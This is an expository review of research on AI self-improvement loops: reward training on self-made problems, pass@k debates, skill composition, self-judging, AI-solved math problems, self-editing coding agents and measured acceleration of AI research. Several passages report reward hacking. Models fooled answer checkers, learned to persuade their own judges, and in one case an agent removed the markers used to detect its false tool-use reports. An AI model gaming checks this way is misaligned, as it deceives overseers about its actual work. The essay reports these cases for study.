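In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had a model write its own intermediate problems. They chose 110 university-level integrals that GPT-4o could solve and a Llama model with 3 billion weights could not. They set aside 100 for testing and generated about 500 variants of each of the other ten. These variants were meant to be easier, and they included variants of variants, up to three levels deep. A program checked the model's answers by comparing them with numerical estimates of the integral over several short intervals.

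Training by reward on the variants raised the model's accuracy on the 100 test integrals from 1% to 82%. The untrained model had solved only 2% when given ten attempts per problem. When the model was trained the same way on only the ten original integrals, its accuracy never exceeded 3% and fell to zero within 30 steps. Simonds and Yoshiyama attribute the success to the gradual increase in difficulty. That is plausible, but the successful run also had about 5,000 training problems, while the failed one had ten. Training on several thousand ordinary textbook integrals would have shown how much the variants themselves contributed.

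The model was bad at identifying easier problems. One of the paper's examples starts from the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1). The denominator is (x² + 1)², so the fraction reduces to 1/(x² + 1), whose integral is arctan x. The first "simpler" variant is the integral of x²/(x⁴ + 1), which doesn't simplify like this and gives a long expression with logarithms, arctangents and √2. The next variant in the chain is the integral of 1/(x² + 1), which is the original problem in another form.

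Simonds and Yoshiyama report that many variants were harder than the problems they came from, and that about 8% were practically unsolvable. These mistakes wasted compute but did little harm, because training by reward doesn't update the model on problems it never solves. So a model doesn't have to judge difficulty well if it can produce many variants with little compute and a verifier can check the attempted solutions.

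The researchers did much of the work themselves. When they only asked for easier versions, the model wrote nearly the same problem repeatedly. They got more variety by suggesting particular changes, asking for ten variants at a time, varying the randomness of the output, and telling the model to think like Euler or Gauss. They also had to block answers that fooled the checker, such as the integral sign.

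They then tried the method on the 20-question qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Training on variants of questions from earlier years raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 50% to 73%. The model then trained on about 800 variants of each question it still got wrong, which raised its score to 90%. A question counted as solved if any answer during this extra training passed the checker, so the 90% measures the results of a search with a checker rather than ordinary exam performance.

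In the same experiment, the researchers gave the original model, which hadn't had the earlier training, the same kind of extra practice on the questions the trained model had learned to solve, and it solved none of them. This failure is more informative than the score. At least with that amount of practice, the model could take the last step only after an intermediate one, much as a program in Wang's example could reach the best program only through another.

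Other attempts had similar trouble judging difficulty. In *SwS* (2025), a model with 70 billion weights wrote problems aimed at the weaknesses of smaller models. Only about 35% were problems the smaller models solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. The largest groups among the rest were problems they always solved and problems they never solved. *Frontier Learning* generates problems with programs whose settings it changes as the model improves. This gives finer control over difficulty, but only for the kinds of problem such programs can generate.

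*OpenSIR* (2025) goes further and starts from a single trivial mathematics problem. The model writes and solves new problems, and earns rewards for problems that differ from earlier ones and are suitably difficult. It did better than models trained on thousands of problems prepared by people. But its performance levelled off after extended training, and the paper suggests that the model may need better ways to find new kinds of problem within one subject.

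These rewards depend on features of the problem, such as difficulty and novelty, but a problem can be difficult and novel without being a step towards any particular goal. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) instead ties the reward to a goal. It uses two copies of one model. The teacher copy writes practice problems, the student copy trains on them, and the teacher's reward is the student's improvement on a set of real, hard mathematics problems. The model had failed each of these in all 128 attempts. It may still be able to solve some of them, since a problem that it solves 1% of the time has a 28% chance of producing 128 failures in a row.

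The method enabled the student to learn from hard problems when training on those problems alone produced too few successes to learn from. It also avoided the instability and loss of variety that often affected methods that rewarded difficulty or novelty. Sundaram and colleagues found that clear, well-constructed practice problems mattered more than correct answers to them. They conclude that a model can write useful intermediate problems without first being able to solve the hard ones. If that holds more widely, it removes a serious objection to self-made steps, that only someone who can already solve the hard problems can choose the steps toward them.

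The teacher still needs a reliable way to tell when the student has solved a hard problem. In this experiment the researchers had the answers. For an unsolved mathematical problem, a proof checker could check the student's work, but the teacher would get no reward until the student completed a proof. To guide the teacher before then, the researchers would have to choose some easier problems themselves and include them in the set that determines its reward.

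## Can a loop gain what the starting model lacked?

When a model practises on problems it can only just solve, it usually gets better at them. Training may have given it a new ability, or may have made it use an existing ability more often. If training only ever does the second, a loop that trains a model on its own outputs can't get far beyond what the starting model could do with enough attempts. Researchers disagree about which happens, even when a sound verifier checks every answer. The prospects for gaining new abilities are much worse when the model has to judge its own work.

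### What a rise in pass@1 can hide

Most of the studies in this dispute use group relative policy optimization or a variant of it. This form of training by reward favours attempts that score above their group's average, and it measures each score's distance from that average in standard deviations. If one attempt in eight is correct, that attempt gets +2.65, which makes its text more likely, and each of the others gets −0.38, which makes theirs slightly less likely. Since the model wrote every solution that this training reinforces, many researchers suspect that it can't teach the model anything new.

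Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, which gives it a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate to one in two, the gain may be only in reliability, because the base model could already write a correct solution. The trained model will still seem to have learned to solve a problem that was beyond it, because few people would have tried the base model 1,000 times. To distinguish new ability from better reliability, researchers compare the two models' pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, at a large k. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the base model should catch up as k grows.

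No value of k fully settles the matter because, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*, a language model gives every finite text some probability above zero. If a base model gives each token of a 1,000-token proof a one-in-ten chance, it will write that proof on average once in 10^1000 attempts. Raising the proof's probability to one half would be a discovery by any practical standard, even though the base model could in principle have produced it. An improvement in reliability becomes a discovery at some starting probability between 0.001 and 10^−1000, but nobody has a principled way to say where.

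### Trained models that solve fewer problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

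Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions the models solved. The base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model on 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that every line of reasoning in the trained models already exists in their base models. Part of the evidence is that a base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own most typical ones. But that comparison used only two problems, which is very little support for such a general claim. A more informative result is that when researchers trained a base model on solutions written by a stronger model, its pass@k rose at every k. So the limit came from the solutions available to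 learn from, not from the base model's capacity to learn.

*ProRL* (2025) replied that earlier training runs had been too short. It trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer, with several measures to keep its attempts varied, and argued that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed to solve in many attempts. Wu and colleagues, who include four of *ProRL*'s authors, then tested the resulting models on 3,404 questions, with at least 1,024 attempts at each. The second version of the *ProRL* model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model did.

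Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of never solving it in 1,000 attempts, so the question can appear gained or lost when the model's ability to solve it hasn't changed. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses. More seriously, many of the tests check only the final answer, and the base model's answers were much more varied, so it had more opportunities to be right by luck.

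Results varied widely by task. On one graph-colouring task, training raised accuracy in a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts the starting and trained models both solved every problem. On a leg-counting task, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model rose from 4% to 40%. On a few other tasks, including a graph-colouring task with 20 points, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. Models with 14 billion weights lost far fewer questions, but they still lost more than they gained.

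People might expect a different result for agents, since text from the internet contains few examples of a model using tools over many turns. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, tested this with 14 pairs of models on three sets of agent tasks. They gave each base model a simple scaffold that explained the task and tolerated badly formatted tool calls. By 128 attempts, most of the base models had overtaken their trained versions. One of the largest gaps was for a Gemma model with 31 billion weights on WebShop, a simulated online shop:

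| Result of 128 attempts at a task | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 0% | 26% |
| Sometimes succeeds | 88% | 30% |
| Never succeeds | 12% | 44% |

Training turned many tasks that the model sometimes completed into tasks that it always or never completed. As the number of attempts per task increased, larger trained models lost their advantage over their base models sooner. On WebShop, the smallest trained Gemma model stayed ahead of its base model through all 128 attempts, while the largest stayed ahead through only about three.

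These were finished models from several companies, so the losses may come partly from supervised training on written examples. Oh and colleagues also turned off the trained models' written reasoning, which probably disadvantaged them. *KARL* (2026) reports the opposite for agents that search for information. After a round of training by reward, an agent solved some prompts it had never solved before. But these prompts came from the training data, and a few new successes could also come from chance.

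### Skills that training puts together

If a base model can already solve most of a test's problems in a few hundred attempts, training does little to encourage a new skill, and pass@k can't rise much if one appears. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, therefore invented problems that no model could have seen. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in turn to "tiheass" gives "tiheas" and then "saehit".

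The researchers first taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to apply each function individually, given only its name. They then compared ways to teach it to combine functions, and tested it on functions it had never combined in training.

| Further training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| By reward, on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
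| On its own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| By reward, on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model in the last row had never trained on a three-function problem. Most of the starting model's wrong answers to these problems ignored all but one function. After training by reward on pairs, the model never made this mistake, and most of its errors came from misapplying single functions. Yuan and colleagues also trained a model by reward on a mixture of single functions and pairs. On five-function problems, that model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points to about 25 as the number of attempts, k, increased from 1 to 1,024.

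The skill carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on strings raised accuracy on three-number problems from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the basic moves of Countdown; without them it failed completely. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and found that they then solved problems with more numbers, using arrangements of operations that had not appeared in training.

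Llama had already been trained on a great deal of computer code, where functions inside functions are common, so further training may have revived an existing habit of combining functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this doubt in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch, so that they knew everything in its training data.

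The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter by replacing parts of it. If the rules let "ae" become "c" and "bc" become "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The initial training contained only single replacements. During reinforcement learning, the model began to go from "bae" to "a" in one step, and it reused many of these shortcuts on later problems. The starting model failed all 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 hardest test problems, so its average chance of success on them was very probably below one in 10,000. The trained model solved some of them within 16 attempts.

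These problems were hard because solutions had to fit in 256 tokens, and making one replacement at a time used too many tokens. With a higher limit, the starting model might have solved them that way. It is therefore clearer that training produced a faster method than that it produced new answers, though faster methods also let people take on longer problems.

The same thing happened with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on logic circuits. The model was tested on four levels of circuits that were too long for the limit, with 40 circuits at each level. Before training by reward, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. After training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. It also learned a shortcut that nobody had shown it and that no training problem had required.

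In both this experiment and Yuan and colleagues', training a model to imitate its own correct solutions worked much less well than training by reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues could see why, because they could check every step. A correct solution sometimes contains an invalid step that does no harm, and imitation copies that step with the rest. Training by reward also uses the failed attempts, so it makes the invalid step less likely if the step is more common in those.

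### When training can combine skills

Other experiments have found that models don't always learn to combine what they know. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of short algebra questions in which each answer feeds into the next. Training by reward extended a model's skill to chains of three to five questions if it had seen some two-question chains in supervised training, but achieved nothing if it had seen none, even though the model could answer each question separately.

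*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used string functions again, in chains of four. Training by reward alone never reached 3% accuracy. After some supervised practice on combinations, the model reached about 40%, and training by reward then raised this to about 50%.

These results probably differ from Yuan and colleagues' success because of how often the starting model gets a combination right by chance. Their model already solved about 5% of three-function problems, and presumably more with two functions, so training by reward had successes to reinforce, which it lacks when every attempt fails.

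The training problems must also require the skill. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills and found that the models mostly couldn't combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems in pairs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after the same kind of training on single problems.

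The quality of the pieces still depends on earlier training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that, across chess models of many sizes, error in predicting human games was a good guide to how well the models would play after reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that, in mathematical experiments, reinforcement learning mainly helped models carry out plans they already knew, while weak planning kept them from solving unfamiliar problems.

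*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found the familiar narrowing when a model studied worked solutions to the same questions before training by reward. When the model went straight from initial training to training by reward, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Thirty-two attempts are too few to show much about rare solutions, but the result suggests that some of the narrowing comes from earlier training.

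A little outside help can be enough when a model has no successes to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each problem 256 times to find those at or just beyond its limit. In each of three rounds, a stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, and the weaker model was trained on the solutions before reinforcement learning. Its pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that a few well-chosen examples can help a lot, but a loop that starts with the strongest available model has no stronger model to write them.

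The two sides contradict each other less than their papers' titles suggest. Ordinary training by reward, on problems like those the model has already seen, mostly makes the model more reliable but somewhat less varied in its answers. Training that requires new combinations of skills can produce methods that the starting model almost never uses, if that model has the component skills and sometimes combines them by chance. None of these experiments used a model with more than about 35 billion weights, so they don't show how often this happens in the leading companies' far larger training runs.

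### How reliability extends reach

Even if training by reward only made existing skills more reliable, it could still bring new problems within practical reach. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole chain about once in 38,000 attempts, so its pass@1000 is under 3%. If training on short problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes the chain 37% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

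With eight attempts per problem, the original model would almost never solve a 100-step problem, so it could learn nothing from that problem through training by reward. The improved model succeeds at least once in eight attempts 97% of the time. In a loop, one round's gain in reliability can therefore produce the successes needed for discovery in the next round.

As with voting, none of this helps with a step the model always gets wrong. Losing variety is also a danger, because a method the model stops using can't contribute to a later combination. But the losses may not keep growing at the same rate. Compared with their shared base model, the first version of the *ProRL* model had gained 36 questions and lost 163, and the second had gained 48 and lost 175.

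Developers can also reduce the loss. Oh and colleagues made a model's attempts more random on problems that were hard for it and less random on easy ones. In two agent environments, this raised both the model's single-attempt accuracy and the number of tasks it solved over many attempts.

### When the model marks its own work

A model can train on its own outputs without a verifier by judging them itself. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked how this could help, given that it adds no information. They proposed sharpening, in which training shifts the model's probability towards the answers it already rates most highly.

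Suppose a model gives four possible answers with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. One way to sharpen these is to raise each to the fourth power and rescale them to total 100%, which gives about 81%, 12%, 5% and 2%. Accuracy about doubles if the first answer is right, but falls by about half if the second is. Sharpening saves computation because finding the model's most likely answer no longer takes many attempts, but it provides no information about whether that answer is right.

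A verifier can supply what the starting model lacked, so training by reward isn't just sharpening in this sense. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared sharpening with training by reward on mathematics problems, using three models with 3 or 4 billion weights. Sharpening alone brought limited gains and was unstable. Adding a reward for correct answers made the gains larger and the training more stable.

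The model may do better if it judges its own answers, since checking is often easier than solving. Finding two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 is right takes very little. *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) calls the benefit a model can get from checking its own answers the generation–verification gap. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones at all, the gap is zero and filtering its answers doesn't help.

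Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are right, and its own judge accepts 27 of those and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. Of the 41 accepted answers, 66% are right, so training on them could more than double the model's accuracy. But if the model then produces only answers like those 41, the judge accepts them all, so filtering no longer helps and accuracy stays at 66%. The judge's approval rate has risen from 41% to 100%, so anyone who looked only at its verdicts would think the loop had succeeded completely.

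*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs, but their accuracy against hidden correct answers did not change. In a robotics experiment, changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task. Training can have a worse result than stagnation. If it rewards approval, a wrong answer that fools the judge earns as much as a right one, so the model may learn to be more convincing without becoming more correct.

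Many researchers wouldn't notice if a loop's apparent gains weren't real. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, only 60% reported results on tasks that hadn't been used to choose which changes to keep. Even separate tasks aren't enough if they are marked by the judge that helped choose the changes, or by a similar one.

Self-correction within a single answer has the same weakness. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,250 papers found that models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In a test of literary translation with nine models, revision improved fluency and style more consistently than faithfulness to the original. The survey also found that nearly all new systems base their corrections on something outside the model, such as a program's output or a retrieved document.

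### Loops with no outside information

Hector Zenil, a computer scientist, argues that a model must eventually degrade if it keeps training on its own text and the share of outside data falls towards zero. Its text can lose variety and drift away from the truth, and a simple mathematical model of each problem shows how fast it might happen.

In a simplified loop, each model writes N texts and its successor reproduces exactly their mix of types. If N is 1,000 and one text in 1,000 is of some type, there is a 37% chance that the type doesn't appear in a given round, and then no later model will write it. Overall variety, measured as the chance that two random texts differ in type, falls by a fraction 1/N each round on average. With 1,000 texts, half of it disappears in about 693 rounds. With a billion texts, that would take hundreds of millions of rounds, so this effect alone is negligible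 for a large laboratory. Selection can narrow a model much faster, as the experiments with training by reward show, and so can training errors, such as the error avalanches in small transformers.

For drift, suppose a model estimates some quantity, and each round adds a random error of typical size 1. Without correction, the estimate is typically off by 10 after 100 rounds and by 100 after 10,000. If outside data corrects a tenth of the accumulated error each round, the estimate typically stays within about 2.3 of the truth, however many rounds there are. A small but steady supply of outside data is enough to prevent unlimited drift in this example, so the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the supply dwindles away.

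A more general limit comes from a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, M a model, and O text that the model produces without consulting anything else. Then

I(W; O) ≤ I(W; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The text can't reveal more about W than the model already contained, and neither can a successor that trains only on that text. If a model has no information about how a sealed coin landed, no amount of rewriting its own answers will tell it.

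The inequality is correct, but it counts information as available however much work it takes to extract. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, so by this measure a model that knows the number already has full information about them, even though it can't use them until something computes them. A loop that does the computation and trains on the result adds no information in the theorem's sense, but it lets the next model answer at once. Known axioms determine all the mathematics that follows from them in the same way, so the inequality places almost no practical limit on a loop that works on proofs.

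### What a verifier adds

Proof checkers and test suites supply a signal from outside the model, but both are ordinary programs, so in Lu's theory of self-improving agents they don't enlarge the class of tasks that a system can perform. A proof checker does reject wrong proofs however convincing they look, which a model's own judgement can't guarantee. This stops a loop from accepting its own mistakes, provided the formal statement matches what people meant.

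Running experiments can give a loop information that it couldn't get by reasoning over the model's training data. For example, the result of a chemical reaction may not follow from anything in that data, so learning it may require a measurement. In the natural sciences, the data-processing inequality therefore limits a loop that only reasons, but not one that can also run experiments.

A verifier's yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one bit of information, and only about 0.011 bits on average if the probability of success is 0.001. With 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, the verifier supplies at most 160,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. That can be enough to select a much better method from those a model can already assemble, but not to teach it a large body of facts. This fits the experiments above, in which training by reward taught models to combine skills well but relied on earlier training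 to supply those skills. An experiment can return far more information than a verdict, such as a full set of measurements, but each one may take weeks.

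## Does iteration carry over to AI research and open problems?

The experiments on training loops mostly used problems whose answers the researchers already knew. To go very far, a loop would also have to work on unsolved problems and on building better AI, where people often disagree about what counts as an improvement. AI systems have now solved open problems in mathematics, but the evidence on AI research is mixed.

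### Problems that nobody had solved

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so the 372 are about 9% of the problems it tried.

If the model had only one prompt, nobody was feeding it intermediate steps. But a single prompt can start a very long run in which a model tries many approaches and builds on the few that work, so the number of prompts measures human guidance and is a poor measure of how much the model searched. People also chose the problems, and mathematicians had already stated them precisely enough to have a right answer.

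On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator turns each vector in a space into another, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions, at least two, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector, because it has an eigenvector, which it only rescales, and the multiples of that vector form an invariant line. For decades mathematicians had asked whether something similar holds for every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. The paper constructs an operator for which it doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal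 model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The solution was only five pages long, yet specialists had missed it for decades. The difficulty was in finding it, and existence proofs don't address how hard a solution is to find.

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The determinant of a table with rows a, b and c, d is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the determinant is a longer sum of products, some with minus signs, and the permanent is the same sum with only plus signs. A computer can find the determinant of a 20-by-20 table in several thousand steps, but the definition of its permanent has about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The theorem shows that no method can compute permanents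 with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Because this is a claim about every possible method, a person can't prove it by trying methods one at a time. Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean.

November also brought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which people found with AI.

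These results are very hard to reconcile with a ceiling at human level, at least in mathematics. The imitation argument was that a model can't far surpass the people whose writing it learned from, and none of those people had written these proofs. The results are weaker evidence about self-improvement, because people designed and trained each of the models. The proofs show how far successive systems have come with people involved at every step. They also don't show how much of the ability came from training on checked answers, how much from model size and how much from long runs.

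### Where no proof checker exists

About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a proof checker can verify, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Somebody has to read the other 400 or so. A competent reader can at least settle whether a proof is correct, but researchers in other fields may disagree for years about whether a piece of work was worth doing.

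*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A Claude model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs on which they largely agreed. Fable 5 picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would do so 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs, a score of 60% could easily be partly luck.

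Stronger verifiers would help with only part of choosing research directions. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues separate judging a proposal, where verifiers help, from deciding what deserves evaluation at all.

AI has also progressed on work that a program can't mark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They marked the results by the standards they apply to people, and Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In an earlier trial at Epoch, a researcher tried to hand parts of his job over to AI, and it failed every task.

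### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent's scaffold is a program, so the agent can edit it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of that name, does this repeatedly. It makes each change and then tests the result, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before each change.

The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one simple agent. Each round has four steps:

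1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
2. A model reads records of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes a change to its scaffold.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the change.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of real software bugs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A good programmer might have made the changes that the agents made. For example, agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to write several solutions and choose between them. The improved scaffold also helped other language models, so it wasn't merely tuned to one model.

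The best agent had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. A loop that always discarded the lower-scoring agent would have lost these ancestors, and a version without the archive, which always built on its latest agent, gained much less. This is an example of a chain that has to get worse before it gets better, which Christiano's definition allows. It is also some evidence against Ruthenis's view that such detours are hard to find, although the detours here were small edits to one program, unlike the change from horses to cars.

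The model's weights never changed, so the scaffold could only draw out abilities that the model already had. People also supplied the tasks, the selection rule and the loop. Newer models in ordinary scaffolds have since scored well above 50% on the same kind of bug, so training better models has raised scores more than this kind of rewriting did. Scaffolds still matter, whoever edits them. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), a newsletter, reports that a better way of keeping the record of earlier reasoning and actions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a reasoning test from 13.3% to 38.3%.

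The loop also showed why an evaluator inside the system is risky. The researchers asked it to fix a fault in which agents reported using tools they had never run. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the fault.

Later systems change how the loop chooses which agents to edit and how it edits them. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) found that an agent's own score is often a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so it chooses parents by how well their descendants have done. Wang's model of programs that write programs took as given a score for how close a program is to the goal, whereas this method estimates one. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents can also edit the procedure that proposes the edits. The agents added features such as a lasting memory of earlier results, and the paper reports that some of these improvements carried over to other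 kinds of task.

### Whether the improver has improved

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better agents with an update strategy that never changes. Such a system is useful but not recursive.

Chen and colleagues describe a "swap test" that can separate the two in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Researchers apply an earlier and a later version of the improver (the procedure that proposes changes) to the same starting agent, with the same budget, and compare the resulting agents.

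Suppose one improver raises an agent's score from 20% to 30%, and a later improver raises it from 30% to 45%. The second gain is larger, but the agent may have been easier to improve at 30%. A swap test starts both improvers from the agent at 20%. If the later improver reaches 38% and the first reaches 30%, the later one is better. If both reach 30%, the larger gain came from the starting point.

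Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four compared an earlier and a later improver from the same start with the same budget. A common substitute is to compare a run in which the improver can change with one in which it can't. This shows whether letting the improver change helps over a whole run, but the later improver might still be no better than the earlier one.

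Apparent gains can also come from luck. Only 22% of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement checked the results of two or more complete reruns. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments in which up to 20.7% of the changes a loop accepted under existing methods were false improvements. Even a successful swap test covers only one pair of improvers. To show that the gains compound, researchers would need a series of such tests in which each new improver's advantage over the last keeps growing.

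### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence on building successor models comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on unreleased models, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

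Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Possible explanations are that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

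Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when internal models are included. The result surprised some experts, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

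A faster rise in scores doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause it, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

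METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". The doubled pace therefore came from people working with AI. It is good evidence that AI now improves the process that produces AI, but weak evidence that the process would continue without people.

### What a doubled pace requires

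Cotra (2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*) calculates how much faster researchers must be for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Models improve because developers use more computing power for training and find better algorithms. If each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, doubling the pace means going from two units to four. Computing power still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three, which makes algorithmic progress three times as fast. If computing power normally contributes only half as much as algorithms, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

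Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work (L) and computing power for experiments (K). If the two matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(L × K). If K keeps growing as before, doubling that rate takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace, and grow faster still for progress to accelerate further. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that the necessary speed-up in researchers' work is now about tenfold. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up Anthropic staff informally report, although people may be bad at judging how long their work would have taken without AI.

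Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from the fact that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Research did not become eight times as fast, because coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa considered implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and the one about quality is easy to doubt because agents can produce a lot of unneeded code.

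### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures the narrower skill of deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The model being tested designs the experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them, so better programming doesn't raise a model's score. The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks typical of research at the leading companies, and it compares models with the best attempt at each task by 24 human experts.

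A model that matches the expert's result with half the computing power for experiments gets a score of 2. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and a typical run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

But the quality of the models' final results shows no such break and has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be right, because late gains in a project tend to take far more computing power than early ones. If each doubling of computing power adds three points to the result, a model whose choices add another three points will match a second model that uses twice as much computing power. A modest difference in results then looks like a large difference in efficiency.

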